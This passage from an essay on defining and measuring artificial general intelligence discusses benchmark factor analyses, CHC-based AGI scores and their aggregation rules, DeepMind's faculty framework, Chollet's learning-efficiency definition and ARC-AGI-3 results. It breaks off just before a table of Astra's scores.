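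Differences in model size and release date explain some of the correlation between tasks, but not all of it. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between results on 19 kinds of reasoning task, which fell to 0.48 after the effect of size was removed. When Krakauer adjusted for release dates, the share of the largest component fell from 90% to 77%. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and the number of parameters, with the steepest gains among models below about 10 billion parameters.

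Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of what the tasks had in common. When Kearns included size in the analysis and rescaled the scores to follow an S-shaped curve, that factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. However, the same rescaling without size gave almost identical shares. The split therefore seems to come mostly from the rescaling, and the fall in the correlations is better evidence for the argument.

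Model size may also be a cause of improvement across skills rather than a statistical nuisance. If enlarging a model improves its history, arithmetic and coding, developers can raise many skills by changing one thing. But skills can have a common cause without relying on a common ability. Children get better at nearly everything as they get older, but age is not itself an ability. Larger models also tend to be trained on more text about every subject, so they could be learning more separate things.

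Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tackled the problem by controlling for the "base" model, an existing model that developers often copy and train further for different purposes. They analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. Three linked capabilities fitted the scores well: general problem-solving affected instruction-following, which in turn affected advanced mathematics.

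Jin and colleagues then tested one of the links by training three models on roughly 500 examples of following instructions. The models' scores on hard mathematics problems went up, so some apparent progress in mathematics may come from doing what the question asks rather than from better mathematical reasoning. The general capability at the start of the chain was less secure, because it turned into a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions when the researchers added two more base models to the analysis.

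Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as companies specialize. The largest component accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Each group contained seven models, so a few unusual ones could have produced the change.

Krakauer also reports that after removing the general component, most of the remaining correlations were negative, and interprets this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Arithmetic alone could explain most of this. When five benchmarks carry nearly equal weight, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a high leftover on one benchmark requires low ones on others. The average correlation between the leftovers would be about −0.25 even without any trade-off, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. Competition mathematics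 was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests at least two clusters of skills beneath the general factor.

All of these analyses rely on imperfect scores. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models and warn that overall rankings contain a lot of measurement noise, so a higher rank doesn't always reflect a real difference in capability.

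### A giant table of answers

Philosophers have a much older way of separating what a system can do from how it does it. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a line, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. It could discuss surgery, patent law or grief as well as the people who wrote the entries, even though it only looks up stored replies.

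In the Daily Nous discussion, Maudlin uses a table like this to object to Chen and colleagues. He argues that only the people who filled it in were intelligent. He compares judging a machine by its answers to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to recognize an apple, but not for a shopper who knows that people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

The table has unlimited breadth, at least for typed tasks, but no general ability. Every entry is separate, so erasing the answers about surgery would not affect the answers about patent law. Yet a group of such tables could easily have a general factor. Suppose engineers built a hundred of them and left random entries blank, 10% in one table and 60% in another. The fuller tables would do better on every test, and a single factor, *g*, would account for almost all the variation in scores.

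Nobody could build Block's machine, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10<sup>148</sup> possible messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin replies that the size is irrelevant because the example makes a conceptual point, and adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. The second argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

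A language model is far too small to store a reply to every possible question, so when it does well on new ones, it must be reusing something it has learned. The results on fresh Japanese financial exams are therefore strong evidence against a pure lookup table, but a model could achieve them by reusing either many unrelated methods or a single general one.

### A committee behind one interface

Suppose a company builds a thousand narrow programs, each an expert in one field, and puts them all behind one chat window. A simple sorting program sends each question to the right one. If the thousand programs cover every field, the combined system satisfies the expert-in-every-field definition, including Kurzweil's "all at the same time" condition. A large hospital similarly sends patients to different specialists, and people don't usually think of the hospital as having a single general intelligence.

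The committee would have trouble with problems that cross fields. A farmer going through a divorce might need advice that combines family law, tax and the value of a herd with a contagious disease. The company could build specialists for combinations too, but a thousand fields make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Without those extra specialists, some part of the system would have to divide up the problem, detect conflicts between the specialists' answers and resolve them. A program that could do this for any problem would have a good deal of general ability. So a committee of purely narrow programs would probably fall short of a human expert, who deals with such problems regularly.

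Training would also affect a committee differently from a system with one general ability. If engineers taught the committee's tax program a better way to handle uncertain evidence, the medical program would not get better at diagnosis. In the general system, an improvement like that should carry over to diagnosis.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would still test the committee as a single system, since their framework considers what a system can do and not how. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their products work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that scores for a model on its own would be a poor guide to how the complete product performs. They also note that the human brain has specialized but interconnected parts. Krakauer similarly argues that testing a tool-using model without its tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding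 them to write.

These are good reasons to count parts that work together, but they don't justify adding up everything a company has made. As the AGI Society argued about the Navier–Stokes proof, one model's achievement doesn't count as another's. A sensible rule would be to treat the parts as one system if the system itself chooses among them and combines their work. If an engineer picks the best model for each task, the engineer supplies some of the generality.

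### One training task and many abilities

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, think that language models acquired their breadth from a single source. As Musser explains, they were impressed that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, adapting a term from computer science, where an efficient solution to one "complete" problem would also solve a whole class of others. Being able to add helps a model predict the next number in a worked sum, and keeping track of the board helps it predict the next move in a chess column. Models can also call on other programs where they are weak, so in Agüera y Arcas's view language gives them access to still more abilities.

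The best reason to think that a language model differs from a committee of specialists is that it learns from a single training task, predicting the next piece of text. Its developers did not have to build separate programs for translation, poetry and arithmetic. But a single training task doesn't guarantee a single ability. Natural selection also has one criterion, leaving descendants, and it produced eyes, livers and immune systems. Training on text rewards anything that improves the predictions, whether that is a general method of reasoning or a trick that works only for recipes.

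Next-word prediction is also no longer the only training that matters. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlations between benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things, and benchmark scores would look much the same as in a deep world.

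Epoch AI found a small hint of the contingent world in a second, much weaker component of the scores. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on this component by doing well at operating a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" and connected it with Anthropic's focus on coding. The component was only borderline significant, and the models that stood out most date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may not share the weakness in mathematics. Even an improvement in mathematics wouldn't settle the question, since it could come from more training on mathematics or from a more general ability.

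Developers' spending is somewhat better evidence. They pay heavily for industry-specific training material, which they would have little reason to do if general improvements were enough for every field. Still, training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. Outsiders can't easily identify such a benchmark, because they don't know what was in the training data.

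A system could become an expert in every field through either one general ability or many separate skills. If the skills are separate, though, somebody would have to pay to develop each one, and fields with few customers, such as medieval Hebrew pronunciation, would probably come last.

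## Profiles of mental abilities and how they are added up

A definition of AGI can list mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, instead of professions. A lawyer and a nurse know different things, but both have to remember what somebody told them yesterday, so a short list of abilities might cover what people use in thousands of jobs. Psychologists already have such lists and have been testing the abilities on them for a century. But the tests give a system many separate scores, and somebody has to decide which combinations count as general.

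### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The best-known list comes from CHC theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, or working out a rule from examples. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing. People who do well on one narrow ability in a group tend to do especially well on the others in it. The top layer is the general factor, *g*. Carroll built his version of the hierarchy by reanalysing data from 461 earlier studies.

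Psychologists don't agree on the number of broad abilities. The psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16, including smell, touch and control of movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Some experts now think there may be as many as 20, according to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an article about ageing judges. A definition of AGI with ten abilities must therefore merge or omit some of them.

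The theory's name also suggests more agreement than there was. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock suggested the name in 1999 for practical reasons, while several teams were developing overlapping intelligence tests for one publisher. Horn and Carroll continued to disagree about *g*. Carroll thought it might reflect something in the brain that makes thinking faster and more efficient, though he admitted it could be a mathematical artifact. Horn thought it was only a statistical abstraction.

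Critics have called the evidence for CHC theory circular, because test authors designed tests around the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on some of those tests, accepts that this was true in the early years but says independent studies have since supported the theory. He cites one with more than 3,900 people and six sets of tests, in which 65 of the 66 tests fitted their CHC categories. This is good evidence about how abilities vary among people, but none of it came from machines.

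### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors including McGrew adapt CHC theory for testing AI. They choose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points of an "AGI score", and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. They leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts.

Each ability has smaller parts worth a few points each, and the system earns points by passing tests:

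- **Science (2 points).** The top grade on an Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school pupils take, earns one point. Top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology earn both points, and the third subject adds nothing.
- **Common sense (2 points).** The system must exceed 85% on one benchmark and 80% on another, without searching the internet. There is no partial credit.
- **Writing (3 points).** A mark of 4 out of 6 on the essays of the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission, earns all three.

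Exams therefore still count, but each one decides only a few points, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want graders to check that the system hasn't memorized the answers. They describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This should keep the framework useful as tests change, but it also means that two careful graders could reach different totals.

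The framework measures what well-educated people often have in common. CHC theory also includes specialist know-how, as a broad ability called domain-specific knowledge. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists foreign languages, mechanical knowledge and lip-reading among its parts. Hendrycks and his co-authors fold domain-specific knowledge into general knowledge and test only things that most educated people have come across. They say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore score 100% without being able to draft a will. A system with expert skills in every field could score lower because it couldn't remember its clients from one day to the next.

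A perfect score is still a high standard. Hendrycks and his co-authors say it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. It is unclear how many people would reach it, and Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind complain that existing frameworks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

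Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models, one from 2023 and one from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
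| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mostly made-up answers |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mostly perception and visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

This uneven profile is often called jagged. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. GPT-4 had almost certainly passed the bar exam, yet it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

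A zero in the profile doesn't always mean that the ability is absent. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it got 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9%. Khoja also co-authored the framework. GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding made-up answers too, although it made up answers to only somewhat more than 30% of the questions on a difficult factual test. In both cases it fell below a pass mark. The zero for memory storage is closer to a true zero, because the model stopped learning when its training ended and started afresh in each new session.

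One weakness can also lower scores under several headings. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models could mostly do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the puzzle. If so, poor vision lowered GPT-5's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for vision, so it counted at least three times in the average.

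These profiles are now out of date, and there is no official replacement. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published that November, still used the 2025 scores. Newer models would probably earn more points for reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). But one benchmark is not enough to calculate a total score, and a system that had closed every gap except memory storage would still score only 90%.

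Khoja and Hiscott read the 57% score as roughly halfway to AGI. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the gaps but think memory storage needs a breakthrough, so a score near the halfway mark may not mean that half the work is done. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

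### DeepMind's ten faculties

The DeepMind framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten headings, but they are different. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

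The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties, because they require several basic ones to work together.

| | AGI score | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical knowledge | Part of one of the ten abilities | One of many kinds of knowledge, under memory |
| Attention | No heading of its own | One of the ten faculties |
| Speed | One of the ten abilities | A separate measurement for every faculty |
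| Result | Points out of 100 | Ten comparisons with a human sample |

The lists differ partly because they come from different kinds of research. CHC theory relies mainly on correlations between test scores. It has no broad ability for attention, which appears instead under reasoning, working memory and speed, as *How do we measure attention?* explains. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. They leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it, because a self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a hazard in time to react.

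Under their protocol, testers assess the system on each faculty, give people the same tasks, and plot where the system ranks among those people. Testers should keep the tasks unpublished and have an outside party audit them. The tasks should also vary in format, since a quirk in how a task is set out can raise the scores of both people and machines.

Burnell and colleagues prefer a profile because a serious weakness in one faculty probably leaves a system unable to do some things most people can do. A system that couldn't plan, for example, would struggle with long projects however much it knew. A profile can help explain such failures, which a total score hides. They admit that researchers still need to show how strongly each faculty affects practical work, and they don't want cognitive tests to replace trials on the job.

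So far this is mostly a plan, and the paper shows profiles only for three imaginary systems. When DeepMind announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues said that the largest gaps in testing were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These five make up half of the list, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them.

Researchers who publish a profile of a system's abilities still need a rule for deciding whether the system is general. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". If lagging means scoring below the human median, this rule is too strict, because about ten in eleven people would also fail it if the faculties correlated with each other at 0.5.

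### Adding up GPT-5's scores

The AGI score is an average, so a strength can make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

A low score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an average. The geometric mean of *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. Scores of 90% and 10% have an average of 50% but a geometric mean of only 30%. If any score is zero, so is the geometric mean. To avoid this, a researcher can set a floor, a small number that replaces any score below it.

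GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the points available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The results for both models under several aggregation rules are:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% |
| Median of the ten scores | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, floor of 1% | 9% | 39% |
| Geometric mean, floor of one in a million | 0.2% | 15% |
| Geometric mean, no floor | 0% | 0% |
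| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |

The difference between GPT-5's scores of 15% and 39% comes entirely from the number that replaces the zero for memory storage.

### Fourati's coherence measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single rule by using a whole family of them. With scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub> written as fractions of 1, the generalized mean is:

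*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

The number *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, with a floor of one in a million.

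Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had an average of 58%:

| | Average (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati argues that the lower figures are more realistic because people's abilities depend on each other. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and learning requires long-term memory. Extreme imbalance in a person usually goes with serious difficulties in life. Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and found that models with similar averages could differ considerably in coherence.

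The measure reveals imbalance, but its exact value means little because it depends on the choice of floor. For the published 57% profile, it is about 23% with Fourati's floor of one in a million and about 36% with a floor of 1%. Fourati calls the floor a minimal detectable competence, but no memory test can distinguish a score of one in a million from zero, and probably none can distinguish it from 1%.

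The result depends even more on how finely the list divides abilities. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability, and psychologists only later proposed splitting it. If Hendrycks and his co-authors had kept it as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, instead of 0% and 40% on its two parts. The geometric mean of the nine abilities would then be 54%, with no need for a floor, while the average would rise only from 57% to 61%.

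Fourati's appendix has the opposite problem, because it also applies geometric means within each ability. This lowers GPT-5's reasoning score from 70% to 19%, mainly because the model scored zero on adapting to feedback, a part of reasoning worth one point in ten. Some of the zeros only mean that the model missed a pass mark, so treating them as a complete lack of ability seems much too harsh.

Fourati offers some outside support for the measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to the model's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak evidence, because visual puzzles don't test all ten abilities and there is no particular reason to expect the figures to match. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% on these puzzles would imply that it had almost no weaknesses left, even in long-term memory.

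### When a weakness should count

The best way to combine scores depends on whether tasks need the abilities separately or together. Translating a letter takes no memory of last week, so poor memory shouldn't count against a system on that task. Across many such tasks, an average is reasonable. Managing a building project takes planning, memory and the ability to read drawings all at once. A manager who forgot every decision overnight would fail however well they planned, so the lowest score is a better guide for this kind of task.

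People can also lack an ability completely. A blind person with perfect scores on everything else would lose ten points for visual processing and four for visual working memory, for a total of 86%. Without a floor on the scores, their geometric mean would be zero. Nobody thinks that blind people lack general intelligence, so a rule that disqualifies anyone with a single zero can't be right for every ability on the list. A defender of the strict rule could reply that blind people learn about space through touch and hearing, and that a better test would give them credit for it. That seems true, but it means that one ability can sometimes replace another.

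The rules give different results only for systems that score below 100% on some ability. An average reaches 100% only if every score is 100%, and then the other rules give 100% too. But few people will wait for a perfect score before announcing AGI. At an average of 95%, close to the level in Khoja's forecast, a system could score 100% on nine abilities and only 50% on memory storage.

### Arbitrary weights

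The equal weights are easy to criticize. Speed accounts for a tenth of the score, including one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, as many as a system gets for planning. CHC theory doesn't supply the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes another generality score that uses the same theory but gives half of the weight to sensory and motor abilities, so a system with perfect reasoning and language but no senses or body would score 50%.

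Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they chose equal weights to emphasize breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights would not change the score drastically. For example, doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 66%, and doubling the weight of the three memory abilities lowers it to 50%. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, since GPT-5 did at least as well on every ability. The weights therefore matter much more for claiming that a model is "halfway to AGI" than for comparing these two models.

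A fixed list also has an advantage over looser definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can narrow the list after seeing the results without announcing a revision, so a system can't pass by doing well on a convenient selection. The paper calls for disclosure of the remaining discretionary choices. It also notes that covering many kinds of ability isn't the same as coping with new conditions, which this definition doesn't directly require.

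### Human categories and machine abilities

CHC theory is based on differences between people, so it can miss an ability that nearly all adults share but machines lack. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models' performance dropped sharply, though people would hardly notice the difference. No intelligence test has a section on solving the same puzzle at two sizes, because it would show almost no differences between people.

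The pattern of abilities may also be less stable in AI systems. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a critique of how researchers interpret AI test scores, cites another analysis by Krakauer, of four benchmarks. The largest component's share fell from 92% to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A new training method may therefore rearrange the categories, though the exact figures are uncertain because only 22 models had scores on all four benchmarks.

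The same critique reports that models' rankings on psychological tests written for people did not predict their rankings on matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those are traits, not abilities, and acceptable answers about prejudice may be easier for a model to produce than a faked good memory. Still, the result is a reason to check each human test against what models do in practice.

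Hendrycks and his co-authors justify the human list by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to start with people, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the same abilities. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point because they think it likely that some human abilities won't matter for machines and that machines will have some that people lack. Current systems, for example, already take in text without seeing or hearing it.

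### Tools that stand in for an ability

AI companies often work around a weakness without removing it. A model that can't store new memories can reread everything relevant each time, as long as it fits in the context window, the material the model can take into account at once. Developers can connect a model that recalls facts unreliably to a search engine. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it breaks down on tasks that build up weeks of context. A search engine finds facts in a database, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own experience. Hendrycks and his co-authors would accept an added memory module, such as one that keeps adjusting the model's internal numbers as it learns.

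People use tools too, and nobody says that a doctor who keeps patient notes has no memory. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. They do not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to machines. Under their approach, a chatbot that kept good notes could do well on memory even if its model never changed. Such additions can make a very large difference, as the harness that preserved Astra's reasoning did on ARC-AGI-3.

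Burnell and colleagues seem to have the better rule for a definition that concerns what a system can do. If a tool is slow, expensive or unreliable, good tests should show that without anyone having to ban it. A system could answer several of the sample questions for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI* by searching a record of past conversations, because they are about facts, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Skill is harder to write down. Over six months, a trainee bookkeeper would become quicker and better at spotting mistakes, and a model might not get the same benefit from rereading a file of everything the trainee had heard and read.

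## Learning tasks the system was not trained for

Exams and work samples record what somebody can already do, so they mostly don't measure the ability to learn, such as a trainee bookkeeper's ability to improve over six months. Some researchers think that generality lies in this ability. Goertzel's early definition also included it, requiring systems that could learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were created.

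### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then at Google, gives the most detailed version of this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that AI researchers have relied on two ideas of intelligence. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, described AI in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, emphasized tasks that were new to the machines and that nobody had prepared them for.

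A strong human chess player must have learned the game, and could probably have learned many other things instead. A chess program may contain only what its engineers put there, in which case, Chollet argues, the intelligence belongs to the engineers.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into new skills. Roughly, each task contributes this amount to the total:

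*skill* × *generalization difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)

The full formula weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Three of the terms need explaining:

- Priors are the useful information about a task that a system has before it starts practising.
- Experience is the useful new information it receives during practice. If a fast learner has taken in enough after ten steps, Chollet ignores any further steps. If a slow learner needs a hundred, he counts all hundred.
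- Generalization difficulty is how far the test differs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest method that worked in practice also works in the test.

Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the length of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well is 1,000 bits long, but producing it from the untrained system takes only 400 more bits. The system's priors for that task are then 0.6. Now suppose two systems both have priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If one needs experience of 0.2, it scores 1.5. If the other needs 0.8, it scores 0.5. By this measure, the first system is three times as intelligent on this task, although both become equally good at it.

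Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair test has to control.

### Buying skill with data

Chollet's main warning is that developers can "buy" skill by writing in knowledge by hand or adding training data, without making a system any more general. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of video game situations, each with a good move, and in a new situation copies the move from the most similar stored one. It could play any game well with enough stored situations from that game, but it would be useless at the next game until somebody added situations and moves for that one too.

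His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to win.

A system that met Kurzweil's standard by already being able to do every expert's job without practice would score close to zero under Chollet's definition, because it would have nothing left to learn. That score would hardly matter to an employer. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Both points seem right, and Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is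 the only true one.

A system can also learn efficiently without learning a broad range of skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that, on Chollet's definition, a more intelligent system is also more general, since it can learn a wider range of skills. This follows only if the chosen range of tasks is wide, because a system could learn any new board game in minutes and still never learn to write a letter.

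### A newly invented profession

Suppose two AI systems get the same top marks in the exams of every existing profession. Then several towns start growing vegetables in abandoned mines and need inspectors for these farms. The job has no textbook, no exam and no past cases. The first system can't do it until its developers collect thousands of worked examples and retrain it. The second spends two weeks visiting the farms with a miner and a grower, asks questions, makes some mistakes and learns from them.

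Under the expert-in-every-field definition, the two systems both count as AGI until the new profession appears. On a strict reading, the first system then no longer qualifies, even though it has not changed. Under a definition based on learning, the second system ranks higher from the start.

New tasks turn up even within old professions, whenever a parliament changes the tax rules or an office buys different software. A system that needed its developers' help each time would keep falling behind in fields it had once mastered. Learning therefore matters even if, as someone who prefers to judge systems by their existing skills could argue, new professions are rare and mostly combine old knowledge. The first system already knows about rock falls, ventilation and food hygiene, so it might inspect a mine farm passably on the first day. This overlap also makes learning hard to test, because a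 tester needs tasks for which existing knowledge is little help.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 110 of them private.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and AI models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, and rely on basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

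One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer might press a key to see which shape moves, then bump into a guard to find out what happens. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so quick reflexes don't help.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level, and later levels count for more. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

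ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco, and about ten people tried most games. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Both report that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Individuals did much less well, completing 145 of 342 attempts (42%) on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of twelve finished another.

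The baseline for each level is the median among people who completed that level, so matching the baseline on every level is a higher standard than matching a typical member of the public.

### Astra's results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with its reasoning preserved. In the latter setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after the systems could finish the games.

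Astra couldn't have achieved this result by trying moves at random, because every wasted move lowers the score. Its notes show it working out rules and plans in its own shorthand. In one game it wrote a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive and welcomes the explicit models of how each game works, which he has long argued AI needs. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

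ARC Prize also warned against treating the score as proof of AGI, as it had when it launched the benchmark. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and all share one narrow format. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The caution fits the foundation's definition, which refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, because a hundred small puzzle games cover only a tiny sample of those skills.

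The benchmark also differs from Chollet's formula because counting actions measures experience during the game but not priors. ARC Prize tries to keep priors equal by using only ideas that everyone has, but outsiders don't know what Astra practised on beforehand. The foundation suspects that developers' training covered its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right code numbers for the colours in ARC-AGI-2 although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Developers could similarly generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The private games use mostly different rules from the public ones, so Astra must have worked out a good deal while playing, but it is unknown how much of its efficiency came from earlier practice on similar games. Human players who had played video games before also had relevant practice.

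### What the gap between harnesses means

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness deleted the private reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and a list of past moves. Once that record grew too long, the oldest moves disappeared too.

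OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarize the record when it became too long. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, on private games, show the same effect:

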